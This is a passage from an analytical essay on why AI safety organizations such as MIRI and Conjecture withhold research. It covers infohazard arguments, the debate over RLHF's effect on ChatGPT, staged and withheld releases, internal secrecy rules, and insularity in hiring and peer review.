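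3. Publication cannot be undone.
4. The expected harm from releasing a dangerous insight exceeds the cost of holding back the harmless ones.
5. Silence should therefore be the default, and release should need a specific reason.

The argument can hold even if most results are safe to publish. If one insight in a hundred could bring AGI much closer, and nobody can tell which one, it may be reasonable to withhold all hundred.

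### Did alignment research speed up AI?

The most disputed example of alignment work that made AI more capable is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted a basic alignment technique in place so that researchers could study how it failed and build better ones on it. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

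In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argued that RLHF had not mattered much commercially. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that someone else would eventually have developed RLHF. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and compared the product's effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought this figure was far too high until he learned that Habryka was counting all AI investment, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano could accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent in that total. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later.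 Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about what had made ChatGPT popular. Christiano pointed to comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF, that showed only a modest difference. He gave more weight to the conversational format, the easy access and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. Habryka later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a counterexample. In early 2023 it became notorious for hostile replies under the name Sydney, and another writer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought the lack of RLHF had made it commercially unviable. His evidence depends on that guess being right, and Bing also differed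 from ChatGPT in other ways, such as searching the web.

They also disagreed about whether anyone else would have done the same work. Christiano said John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was not an independent example because he was also motivated by safety. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argued that before ChatGPT, a useful idea could have gone unused for some time, because few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning and they faced little commercial pressure.

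Both sides accept that safety-minded researchers sped up AI somewhat, and this step of the argument for withholding research requires no more than that. But RLHF is weak evidence for keeping papers private. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, and the race began five years later, when OpenAI released a free product. A company that had published nothing could have released the same product. The history of RLHF is therefore better evidence about what safety researchers should help companies build than about what they should publish.

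### Can anyone recognize a dangerous result?

Christiano and Habryka knew the technology well but disagreed, even in hindsight, about how much RLHF had mattered. This makes it more plausible that nobody can judge such effects in advance. Similarly, *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks (standard tests for scoring AI models) track general capability, and that it is difficult to predict which ones do not.

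The paper's remedy was to measure the correlation and report it. Some safety research passes that kind of check. According to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), researchers can make models better at detecting anomalies, meaning inputs unlike those they trained on, without substantial "capabilities externalities", its term for side effects that make AI more capable in general. So researchers can often learn something about the danger of a result before they publish it.

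Such measurements can miss some risks, because a method could leave a model's general scores unchanged and still contain an idea that someone else could use to raise them. MIRI's theoretical work could not be benchmarked at all. The premise that nobody can tell whether research is dangerous is therefore strongest for abstract work with no application yet, and much weaker as a reason to withhold experimental results that researchers could test.

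### Publication cannot be undone, but others may publish first

Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, notes in its summary of writing on information hazards that it is much easier to reveal a secret than to make published information secret again. It also recommends asking how "counterfactually rare" the information is, meaning how many people already have it or will soon find it anyway. If another group is going to publish the idea next spring, withholding it delays its release by only a few months.

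Withholding research can also have permanent consequences. If researchers keep a useful alignment method private until after someone builds AGI, they can no longer publish it in time to help.

A simple inequality shows how these considerations fit together. Let $B$ be the number of days by which publishing a result would advance alignment research. Let $p$ be the probability that the result also helps capabilities, $H$ the number of days by which it would then bring AGI closer, and $r$ the fraction of that speedup that would not have happened anyway. If a day of lost time cancels out a day of alignment progress, publication is worthwhile when

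$$B > p \times r \times H$$

Suppose a result has a 10 percent chance of bringing AGI 180 days closer, and two-thirds of this speedup would have happened anyway. The right side is 0.1 × 1/3 × 180, or 6 days, so MIRI should publish if doing so would advance alignment by a week. If nobody else is anywhere near the idea, $r$ is 1 and the threshold rises to 18 days, so MIRI should not publish for a week's gain. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses. But the inequality shows that whether publishing does more harm than silence depends on the result and on how much publishing it would advance alignment.

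### Kantrowitz's case for openness

The harms of secrecy are easy to underestimate because they build up slowly. Kantrowitz (1989), a Dartmouth engineering professor who had run a research laboratory, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that they outweigh the benefits even for military technology, at least in a long peacetime rivalry.

In Kantrowitz's account, science advances by trying out new ideas and eliminating errors. A young outsider with an unwelcome idea usually has to win support outside a hierarchy before anyone inside will listen, which is much harder when the project is secret. Errors also last longer in secret projects. Ordinary errors can be corrected without embarrassing anyone powerful, but powerful people have reason to protect what he called "cherished" errors. Critics in open science attack these at meetings and in journals, whereas in a secret project the dispute becomes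 political and the side with more influence wins. He thought secrecy did the most damage to projects that aimed for a large advance, because planners cannot foresee the mistakes.

He also thought that secrecy corrupts an organization gradually, as its members learn that they can use it to hide failures and advance their careers. A new organization formed in an emergency may avoid this for a while because its members bring good habits with them. He used this to explain the success of secret science in the Second World War.

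Cryptography was one of Kantrowitz's examples. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had objected that open research by a handful of mathematicians could alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. Kantrowitz argued that if a small open program could find what other countries' best secret efforts had missed, it could also find what the NSA had missed.

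The essay has few concrete examples, as one of Nonlinear's researchers complained. The same researcher asked why private companies, which also develop products in secret, do not fail the way Kantrowitz expected governments to. A colleague suggested that profits discipline companies, whereas a government's success is harder to measure.

The NSA's history also suggests that secret organizations do not inevitably decay, because the agency was still well ahead of open science more than 20 years after its founding. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and learned that the NSA already knew about it. Academic cryptographers did not publish the technique until 1990.

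MIRI had no profits to show whether its research was working, and it was much smaller than the NSA, so it had fewer people inside to catch mistakes. It was also attempting a very large advance, the kind of work Kantrowitz expected secrecy to harm most. But after about four years its leaders admitted that their main project had failed, and people protecting a cherished error would have been slower to admit it.

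Together, the premises justify checking a result before releasing it, and keeping it private for longer if the check raises concerns. They do not justify withholding results indefinitely without a check, or refusing to show them to trusted outsiders.

### Two narrower policies

OpenAI took a more limited approach with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. It published a paper about the model and released a small version, but held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and let several universities study the risks in the meantime. It released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

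Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. In August 2019 two graduates of Brown University announced their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so the delay could only have kept the model from others for a few months. OpenAI did not know in February what people would do with the model, so the absence of misuse does not show that caution was a mistake. The policy also had stages at which OpenAI could change it in response to new evidence.

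The more recent case involves a greater danger. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said that there was no immediate threat and that newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms.

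On November 30 Anthropic had published other research by its AI on lattice cryptography, one of the foundations of the newer standards, including a new attack. Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that this attack would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten systems in use. Within one week, the same company published an attack that nobody could carry out and withheld methods that might endanger working systems. Schneier (2026) had made the same distinction in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* between a result worth publishing and one that breaks real traffic. The infohazard explanation predicts this close fit between secrecy and danger.

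| | GPT-2 | Cryptography findings | MIRI's 2018 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Attacks on encryption now in use | Unidentified ideas that could speed up AGI |
| Withheld | Larger versions of one model | Methods, dates and affected algorithms | Most research results |
| Outside recipients | Partner universities | US government | None specified; sharing with selected groups was an option |
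| Likely end | Release in stages if no misuse appeared | No date given; danger falls as systems change encryption | Whenever MIRI saw a reason to release |

Organizations with narrower policies name a particular hazard, share the research with people who can do something about it, and keep other work public. They also use the delay to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer encryption by the middle of 2027 and have urged others to hurry. Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but warns that a few laboratories cannot contain mathematical discoveries. She has a commercial interest, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But two companies did find weaknesses separately, which suggests that the secret may not last long.

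Even this limited secrecy caused problems. Rumors spread before the companies said anything, and many were unfounded, according to Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) reported that mixed messages from government and industry left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while the price of Bitcoin plunged. Bostrom had warned that trying to conceal an idea can signal its value to an adversary. He also noted that the danger can come from having only partial information, in which case the best response may be to reveal more. The joint statement did this by ruling out some of the worst fears.

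Who receives the research also matters. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so it could exploit a weakness as well as help to repair it.

MIRI would have had serious difficulty copying these policies. OpenAI could describe GPT-2 and still withhold the full model, but describing a dangerous idea may give it away. The cryptography case shows that this difficulty can sometimes be overcome. The methods there are ideas too, and the companies explained the kind of danger without revealing how the attacks work. MIRI partly did this when it told the public that it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent. It could also have shown its work to outside reviewers. Cryptographers have recently formed a group to review results found by AI, and Schneier noted its creation before the joint statement appeared.

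### Commercial confidentiality

Another reason for AI companies to keep research private is that their competitors would use it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither the size nor the training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition.

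Google became more secretive at about the same time. The Washington Post reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told researchers in February 2023 that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

These rules are better suited to protecting a company's commercial interests than to preventing harm from dangerous research. Launching a product does not make a dangerous idea safe, and neither does waiting six months, unless someone uses the time to prepare a defense. But six months is long enough for a company to exploit a lead over its rivals.

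A company can have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the same research. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it generally did not publish research on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress. This is an infohazard argument, but the policy also keeps Anthropic's methods from its competitors. Outsiders could learn more about the company's motives from how it handles results that are commercially valuable but harmless, or dangerous but commercially worthless. The cryptography findings are closer to the second kind. Two rivals coordinated in withholding them, which would be odd if each were protecting a trade secret, although they also used the announcement to advertise what their unreleased models could do.

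The commercial secrecy explanation overlaps with threat rigidity, because losing knowledge to competitors threatens a company's vital interests. Asija and Ringov found that fear of this loss can make a firm's research more rigid. MIRI sold no products, so trade secrets are not a plausible explanation for its policy.

### What fear of infohazards explains

The danger of publishing can explain why MIRI reviewed its results before release, was cautious about general ideas whose uses it could not foresee, and kept some apparently harmless mathematics private. Its leaders could have made all these choices without being rigid, or even mistaken.

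Fear of infohazards does not explain why Soares's paper on how an AI can trust its successors was delayed, and it is a poor reason to skip outside review. It also gives leaders no reason to withhold harmless information from staff or to stop them from making unrelated decisions.

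## Who knew and who decided inside secretive organizations

Constriction of control means that influence moves to fewer people, which can happen whether or not an organization publishes its research. A laboratory could share nothing with outsiders while all its employees know about every project and vote on what to release, and another could publish everything while one director chooses all the research.

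In a research organization, constriction of control mostly affects who is allowed to know what colleagues are doing and who is allowed to release their work. Knowledge matters because people can't object to a project they have never heard of. The theory also requires that control narrowed over time. If a founder has always made every decision, control is concentrated but has not constricted.

### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

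Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and worked on logical induction. She described her time there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and for some years helped MIRI recruit. Taylor remembered the early research as an extension of the interesting conversations that had attracted her to MIRI.

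In her account, this changed when timelines shortened. At a conference in early 2017, another attendee said that a "short timelines bug" was going around, and she heard that a prominent researcher was persuading people to expect human-level AI in 5 to 15 years. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner. One person told her that his estimates only got shorter, so he had decided to adjust all at once.

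MIRI then became very secretive. Many researchers worked on secret projects that Taylor learned almost nothing about. She and others were told not to even ask one another what they were working on, since a colleague might then have to admit to being on a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to discuss their work with an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor identified the executive as Soares in a follow-up post, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021).

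If Taylor's account is right, it matches the 1981 model better than anything in the policy MIRI announced in November 2018, because researchers could no longer see one another's work and one person above them gained influence over who collaborated with whom. MIRI's internal secrecy would also have begun more than a year before that announcement. This agrees with MIRI's statement that it had been withholding more results since early 2017, although Taylor could have read that statement before she wrote her account.

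The rule against asking is hard to reconcile with one of the reasons Soares gave for privacy in 2018, that it would let researchers discuss new ideas with colleagues before worrying about whether the ideas were safe. Perhaps people talked freely within each project but not between projects. MIRI may also have dropped the rule by then, since Taylor had complained about it and thought MIRI might have changed it as a result.

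Taylor also met resistance when she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. She was told that a serious conversation about timelines among people in her circle would make AI come sooner. But MIRI's senior staff had said publicly, in a 2017 strategy update, that they now thought AGI was more likely to arrive soon, while Taylor expected it to take longer. If MIRI's leaders were the ones who discouraged her, they were applying the argument more strictly to her forecast than to their own. However, she does not say who it was, and a detailed estimate might attract more attention than MIRI's brief remark.

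Her most general complaint, in *Occupational Infohazards*, was that nobody could check whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information needed to judge it was also secret. For example, MIRI withheld some mathematics about extortion and committing to an action in advance, mostly without specifying what harm it feared. She felt constant pressure to consider the dangers of publishing, but none to consider the dangers of withholding. She mentions no independent reviewer with access to the secret work.

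### How her former colleagues responded

Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but he felt she had misunderstood or misconstrued him in several conversations. He remembered regular miscommunications between them before she left.

He also gave a different history of the rule. In his version, various researchers wanted to do closed research, and everyone then argued about how much privacy a project could have. They agreed that its leader could keep the results and direction private, but it was less clear whether the list of participants could be private too. Soares wanted people to stop circling these questions and get back to work, so he told them to come to him if they were having trouble. Taylor answered that she specifically remembered the rule coming from the top down at a meeting. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered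 it, but said Yudkowsky had not disputed it when they spoke about it recently.

In Soares's version, control constricts much less, because project leaders decided what to keep private and he only offered help. But control can constrict without anyone intending it. If researchers save trouble by taking their questions to an executive instead of one another, the executive ends up knowing more than anyone else.

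In another dispute, Taylor had understood Soares to say that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available, and that she could work out how to combine them. Soares said he had only meant that nobody could rule this out, and that he had not expected either of them to produce a working design. Taylor added his correction to her post but maintained that her reading was reasonable. After several such exchanges, one reader concluded that her summaries of what other people said were more likely than not to misrepresent what they meant.

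Salamon, who had been a leader at CFAR, was much more sympathetic to Taylor's account. She wrote that she had hoarded information there so that staff could not affect CFAR's plans in ways she couldn't predict. She said she had also told different people different stories about how their work would help save the world, though none that she believed to be false. She described herself as often defensive and prone to flinch from anything that would cause change.

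Salamon's account is close to what threat rigidity describes, and she was the person who held control. But it concerns CFAR, not MIRI's rules for research, and she did not attribute her behavior to fear of AGI. She thought such conduct was common and that people at CFAR had mostly picked it up by imitating other institutions. That fits field immaturity at least as well as threat rigidity, since a young organization without settled practices has to copy those of others.

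Taylor's account is one person's memory of events four years earlier, and she had disagreed with MIRI's leaders about both timelines and openness. Soares's version agrees that MIRI had closed projects in 2017, that its researchers debated privacy among themselves, and that he was the person to approach, so her account is good evidence on those points. It is weaker evidence about who made the rule, how long it lasted and how many people followed it. It also can't show that fear of AGI caused the secrecy, because MIRI began new software research in 2017, which could also explain the timing.

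### Conjecture's written policy

Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London, left a much clearer record. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in late 2021, and in July 2022 it published its internal infohazard policy. The policy applied only to information that could speed up AGI, and explicitly excluded information that would merely damage the company's reputation. Its examples included code for training neural networks faster, and even the fact that Conjecture was interested in using a published technique to do this, since that could draw attention to the technique.

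Every project had one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What is needed to move to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Agreement of all project members and the coordinator |
| Private | Specified groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organization | Agreement of all project members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Not applicable |

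Within the company, secret projects were "need to know", so employees had to ask whether the other person needed the information before mentioning one. They could tell colleagues that they were working on something secret, but nothing more. Leahy, the chief executive, was the infohazard coordinator, the one person with access to every secret and private project, and the policy named three successors to that role in order. Conjecture gave one person this access because it wanted someone who could settle unclear cases, and it thought that whoever was running the company needed an overview of all its work.

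Conjecture's policy made it easy to start a project in secret. Anyone could ask to do so, and Leahy had to justify any refusal. New projects that could conceivably advance AI capabilities were supposed to start out secret. Releasing the results was much harder, because everyone on the project had to agree and outsiders had to be consulted. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, as the outsiders, but it was still asking people to take part when it published the policy.

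Knowledge was therefore highly concentrated at Conjecture, whereas the power to release it was not. Leahy knew about everything, but he could not publish a team's secret if even one member objected. Most of his special powers were for keeping information in. He could stop a team from admitting a new member even if the team was unanimous, and he decided whether a leak had been intentional, which meant dismissal. (If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide.)

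Threat rigidity does not explain why a junior engineer could stop the chief executive from publishing. Requiring everyone to agree makes publication unlikely, but a company would also want that if it thought publishing was dangerous and irreversible.

Conjecture knew its secrecy had drawbacks. In its policy, it described 99 percent of ideas as "brain food", valuable only because people share them, and warned that secrecy can lead to duplicated work and poor oversight. It planned to review the policy with all its staff every quarter. Like the list of drawbacks that Soares gave in 2018, this awareness counts somewhat against threat rigidity as the cause.

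### How likely thirty people are to keep a secret

Conjecture justified these compartments with a short calculation. If each of $n$ people keeps a secret with probability $q$, and they do so independently, the probability that all of them keep it is

$$P = q^n$$

For 30 people, this gives:

| Reliability of each person | Chance that all 30 keep the secret |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

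Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak.

Independence here means that knowing whether one person leaks would not change the odds that another will. This is doubtful in a small company, where people have the same training, the same friends and similar beliefs about the danger. If they tend to be careful or careless together, the chance that everybody stays silent is higher than the formula gives. At the extreme, if either all 30 would leak or none would, and each is 95 percent reliable, that chance is 95 percent instead of 21 percent. The reliability figures were also only illustrations, and the calculation treats everyone as equally trustworthy.

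Compartments reduce how much a single leak reveals, but they don't make it less likely that something leaks. Suppose that 30 people who are each 95 percent reliable work on six secret projects, with five people on each. Leaving aside the coordinator, the formula gives each secret a 77 percent chance of surviving, because only five people can reveal it. But the chance that all six survive is still 21 percent, because any of the 30 people could leak. Compartments don't limit what the coordinator could reveal, since he knows all six secrets.

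An organization with a valuable secret could make the same calculation, and limit who knows the secret in the same way, even if nobody there felt threatened. But the case for these limits is weaker in a smaller group. Ten people who are each 99 percent reliable would all keep a secret about 90 percent of the time, so limiting who knows it might do more harm by restricting conversation than good by preventing leaks.

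### The dispute over Conjecture's openness

In 2023 two anonymous authors published a long critique of Conjecture. They considered its infohazard policy a fairly standard way to separate projects, like those hedge funds and classified research programs use, but worried that it gave Leahy even more power than the head of a technology company usually has. Employees might not know about a large part of the company's work, so they would be less able to question its strategy or notice if the company was making AI more dangerous. The critics were unsure how serious this was in practice. They also believed that Leahy, or a majority of the owners, could overturn the policy.

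The critics also reported that people who gave Conjecture private feedback often got defensive replies that missed the point, and that the company had little contact with machine learning researchers outside AI safety. Conjecture had also withheld the details of its new research direction, an attempt to build AI that reasons in limited, humanlike ways. The critics suggested that if the details were dangerous, Conjecture could share them with a small group of trusted researchers.

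Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and denied that it was closed to scrutiny. It said that in 2022 it had discussed its strategy with a major funder and about 15 people who helped distribute that funder's money. It described this as a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organization had undergone. It had a standing offer to debate anyone, and had sometimes turned down private debates because the other person would not speak on the record. The critics softened their tone and removed a few details, but kept their main claims.

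The reports of defensiveness are hard to assess because the critics were anonymous and some of their sources asked for confidentiality. Their point about Leahy is much easier to check, since it follows from the published policy, and Conjecture's reply did not address it. Talking openly to funders does not solve that problem either. A company raising money has good reason to explain itself to potential funders, but they are poorly placed to notice what its employees don't know.

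Conjecture hoped other organizations would adopt similar rules so they could share secrets with one another more safely. By mid-2023 many had expressed support, but according to Conjecture none had publicly committed to such a policy. It isn't clear whether Conjecture ever completed its panel of outside reviewers.

### Compartments as a symptom or a precaution

Readers of Taylor's account disagreed about whether it is reasonable to keep secrets from colleagues. One called the practice "nuts", because MIRI's researchers already understood the danger and would need to talk freely to have any advantage over the rest of the world. Others replied that military and intelligence organizations routinely keep such secrets, even within small groups, and that in some places people can't admit a project exists. They said the purpose is to limit the damage when someone makes a mistake, which will happen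 eventually even if everyone is trustworthy. Another added that by the time an organization knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start designing rules.

These replies show that compartments are not in themselves a symptom of threat, but not that MIRI's particular rule was sensible. Taylor pointed out that a ban on asking what colleagues were doing concealed only who was on a secret project, and knowing that would hardly help anyone build AGI. MIRI could have let people say they were working on something secret without saying what it was. Conjecture, which was at least as worried about leaks, later adopted this rule and managed with less secrecy among colleagues. One possible defense of MIRI is that a list of participants can reveal a project's subject if everyone knows what each person specializes in. Another reader suggested that researchers may have preferred to say nothing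 at all because it was simpler than remembering what they were allowed to mention.

Conjecture's policy is difficult to count as constriction of control for a more basic reason: the company developed it in its first few months. Its founders were certainly afraid, since the policy states that AGI is not many years away and that companies are racing to build it, but there was hardly any earlier, more open period from which control could have tightened. MIRI did have one, which makes it the better test case, but the evidence about it is less reliable.

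A later project at MIRI suggests that staff may restrict themselves more than their leaders ask. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa, who worked on the project, first said that not sharing Soares's ideas was a precondition of working with him, then corrected this to say that Soares had demanded it in only a couple of cases. Soares said he had tried to tell the team that they owed privacy to the project's leader, not to him, but that this had perhaps not got through. The dispute with Taylor was similar, in that she remembered as an order what he remembered as an offer of help. When an executive is known to worry about leaks, staff may guess what he wants and err on the side of silence without being ordered to.

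In this case, secrecy delayed useful criticism. Kwa wanted the project to become less private so that the team could get feedback on its ideas. When they eventually spoke to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain.

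## Hiring, friendship and review within a small circle

A group that publishes everything can still miss useful criticism if its recruits, reviewers and advisers all know one another.

Insularity means relying on a small, interconnected circle for staff, ideas, money and criticism. Specialization can look like insularity from outside. Heart surgeons mostly train, hire and review other heart surgeons, because few other people can judge the work. They would be insular only if they overlooked a capable surgeon because none of them had met her. Insularity also differs from geographic clustering. AI safety work is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, but many researchers in the same city may never have met, and a small circle can stay connected across continents through an online forum.

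One way to measure insularity is to compare how often an organization picks insiders with how many of the qualified people are insiders:

$$R=\frac{\text{insiders' share of the people chosen}}{\text{insiders' share of the people qualified}}$$

If insiders make up 60 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of hires, $R$ is 1.5, which suggests insularity. If they make up 60 percent of both, $R$ is 1, and the hiring is not insular even though most of the new staff know one another.

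It is hard to decide who counts as qualified. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a simple definition under which AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It also presents evidence that members of the AI safety community often speak and act as if the field were narrower. Someone who studies racial bias in AI is a colleague left out of the circle under the broad definition, but works in a neighboring specialty if the field covers only catastrophes from advanced AI.

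### Hiring

Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, Dovetail, told a reporter in 2025 that it was much easier to assess someone he already knew. An unknown applicant, he said, was "literally a random person from the internet". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which quotes him, also describes the staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. It has also hired from organizations tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible and counts AI among its top concerns. It would be hard, according to Transformer, to find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends or partners in the same office or at an AI company.

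These are a reporter's examples, so we cannot estimate $R$ from them. Estimating it would take a survey of where staff came from and whom they knew before they applied, along with the same information about rejected applicants. Transformer is also partly inside the circle, since its main funder is a large donor to AI safety groups. That gave it good access and perhaps a reason to report gently, though it did not.

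Altair preferred acquaintances because vetting takes time, a reason unrelated to fear. MIRI used to require recruits to share its view of the problem, which is a stricter filter because it selects for belief as well as familiarity.

### Peer review

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in machine learning venues. In a 2023 post on LessWrong, which Transformer summarizes, he listed three answers:

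- Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
- They did not know how to write machine learning papers.
- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

The first answer is plainly insular, because it assumes that no stranger could have anything useful to add. The second is unsurprising in a young field where many people never trained as academics. The third is a common reaction to paperwork of any kind. Nobody in Krueger's account mentions the danger from AI, though he was summarizing a few conversations rather than conducting a survey.

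Krueger also suspected, in what he called a cynical view, that staying out of academic venues protects researchers from more skilled competitors. Commenters pointed out that anyone can read a forum post for free. One commenter thought that preparing work for conferences could halve some people's research output.

Mainstream machine learning researchers also post papers online before review, and some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT write their reviews. AI safety researchers are therefore not unusual in being impatient with peer review, but some of their work goes instead to a more unusual venue, the AI Alignment Forum. This selective offshoot of LessWrong admits only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. The discussion there is fast and detailed, but readers who share an author's assumptions are likely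 to miss the same mistakes.

The cost of this is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let $p$ be the probability that a reviewer misses a serious flaw, and $\rho$ the correlation between two reviewers' misses. The probability that both miss it is

$$P=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each reviewer misses 20 percent of flaws, two reviewers whose errors are independent both miss only 4 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same people, they both miss 12 percent, and the second reviewer catches only about half as many additional flaws.

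There is little data on how much outside checking alignment research gets. In a pilot for a larger study, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations in some depth. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 percent, the upper limit of Navaie's 95 percent confidence interval. If the planned sample of 30 papers also contained none, the upper limit would still be 11 percent.

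Navaie coded the papers alone and had no mainstream papers for comparison. New papers are also unlikely to cite replications of their own findings. The result suggests that outside checks before publication are uncommon in alignment research, but not that they are rarer there than elsewhere.

AI companies sometimes review their researchers' work for how it will look rather than for accuracy. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances.

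### Urgency as a reason to skip review

Two of the people Transformer interviewed linked the neglect of peer review to speed. This is the most direct evidence that a sense of threat reduces the criticism AI safety researchers receive.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. He said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing."

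Hobbhahn argues that results go out of date, which would be true even for a researcher with no fear of AI. The argument also justifies less than it seems to, because a group can post a paper online the day it is finished and submit it to a conference the same week. The three-month wait then delays only the reviewers' comments.

Hilton's remark is closer to threat rigidity, because the approach of AGI is the reason for not writing. But he was imagining someone else's reasoning, and a calm person who expected AGI soon might agree with it. A month of writing takes up about 4 percent of the remaining time if AGI is two years away, but 0.4 percent if it is twenty years away. Soares had made a similar argument for MIRI's secrecy in 2018.

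How people replace peer review would be better evidence of threat rigidity than the reason they give for skipping it. Researchers who are short of time would likely look for faster criticism, for example by paying two experts they have never met to read a draft within a week. Researchers affected by threat rigidity would show the draft to their usual colleagues. The people Krueger talked to sound more like the second group, but they described their habit as a convenience rather than a response to an emergency.

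### Whose opinions count

Many insiders think the field listens to too few people. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean of the research organization FAR.AI interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean chose them for their varied opinions and backgrounds, their seniority and how easy they were to reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available.

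McLean asked what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. Eight people said it was too insular, and four said its members did not think enough for themselves. More may have held these views, because McLean counted only people who brought them up.

The eight meant several different things. Two thought the field had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias, and two wanted more contact with academia. Others complained that computer scientists ignored the social sciences, or that jargon like "p(doom)" put newcomers off. Ajeya Cotra said that secrecy is a sign of weak results, since secret work gets little feedback and people with impressive findings are tempted to share them. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, and that some people wanted to work only with those who already agreed with them. The four who worried about deference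 named Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom among the few thinkers whose errors everyone else might adopt.

McLean interviewed seventeen people who could be tracked down, and they are not a good sample of the field. Nearly half of these mostly senior insiders criticized their own community's insularity, several of them under their own names. Their frankness matters because threat rigidity predicts that a group will play down dissent if it faces an outside threat and expects to win. The evidence would be stronger if McLean had not sought out diverse opinions.

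Researchers have measured one part of the complaint, the gap between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers on the two subjects from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified papers by keywords, and authors by their papers. Of all co-author links, 83.1 percent joined people in the same category. For safety researchers, the figure was 73.5 percent.

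Some of this gap comes from the method, because co-authors share at least one paper and therefore some of the evidence that decides their category. The gap is smaller when the measure includes more distant connections in the network. On that measure, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with an expected 21.5 percent if the labels were random.

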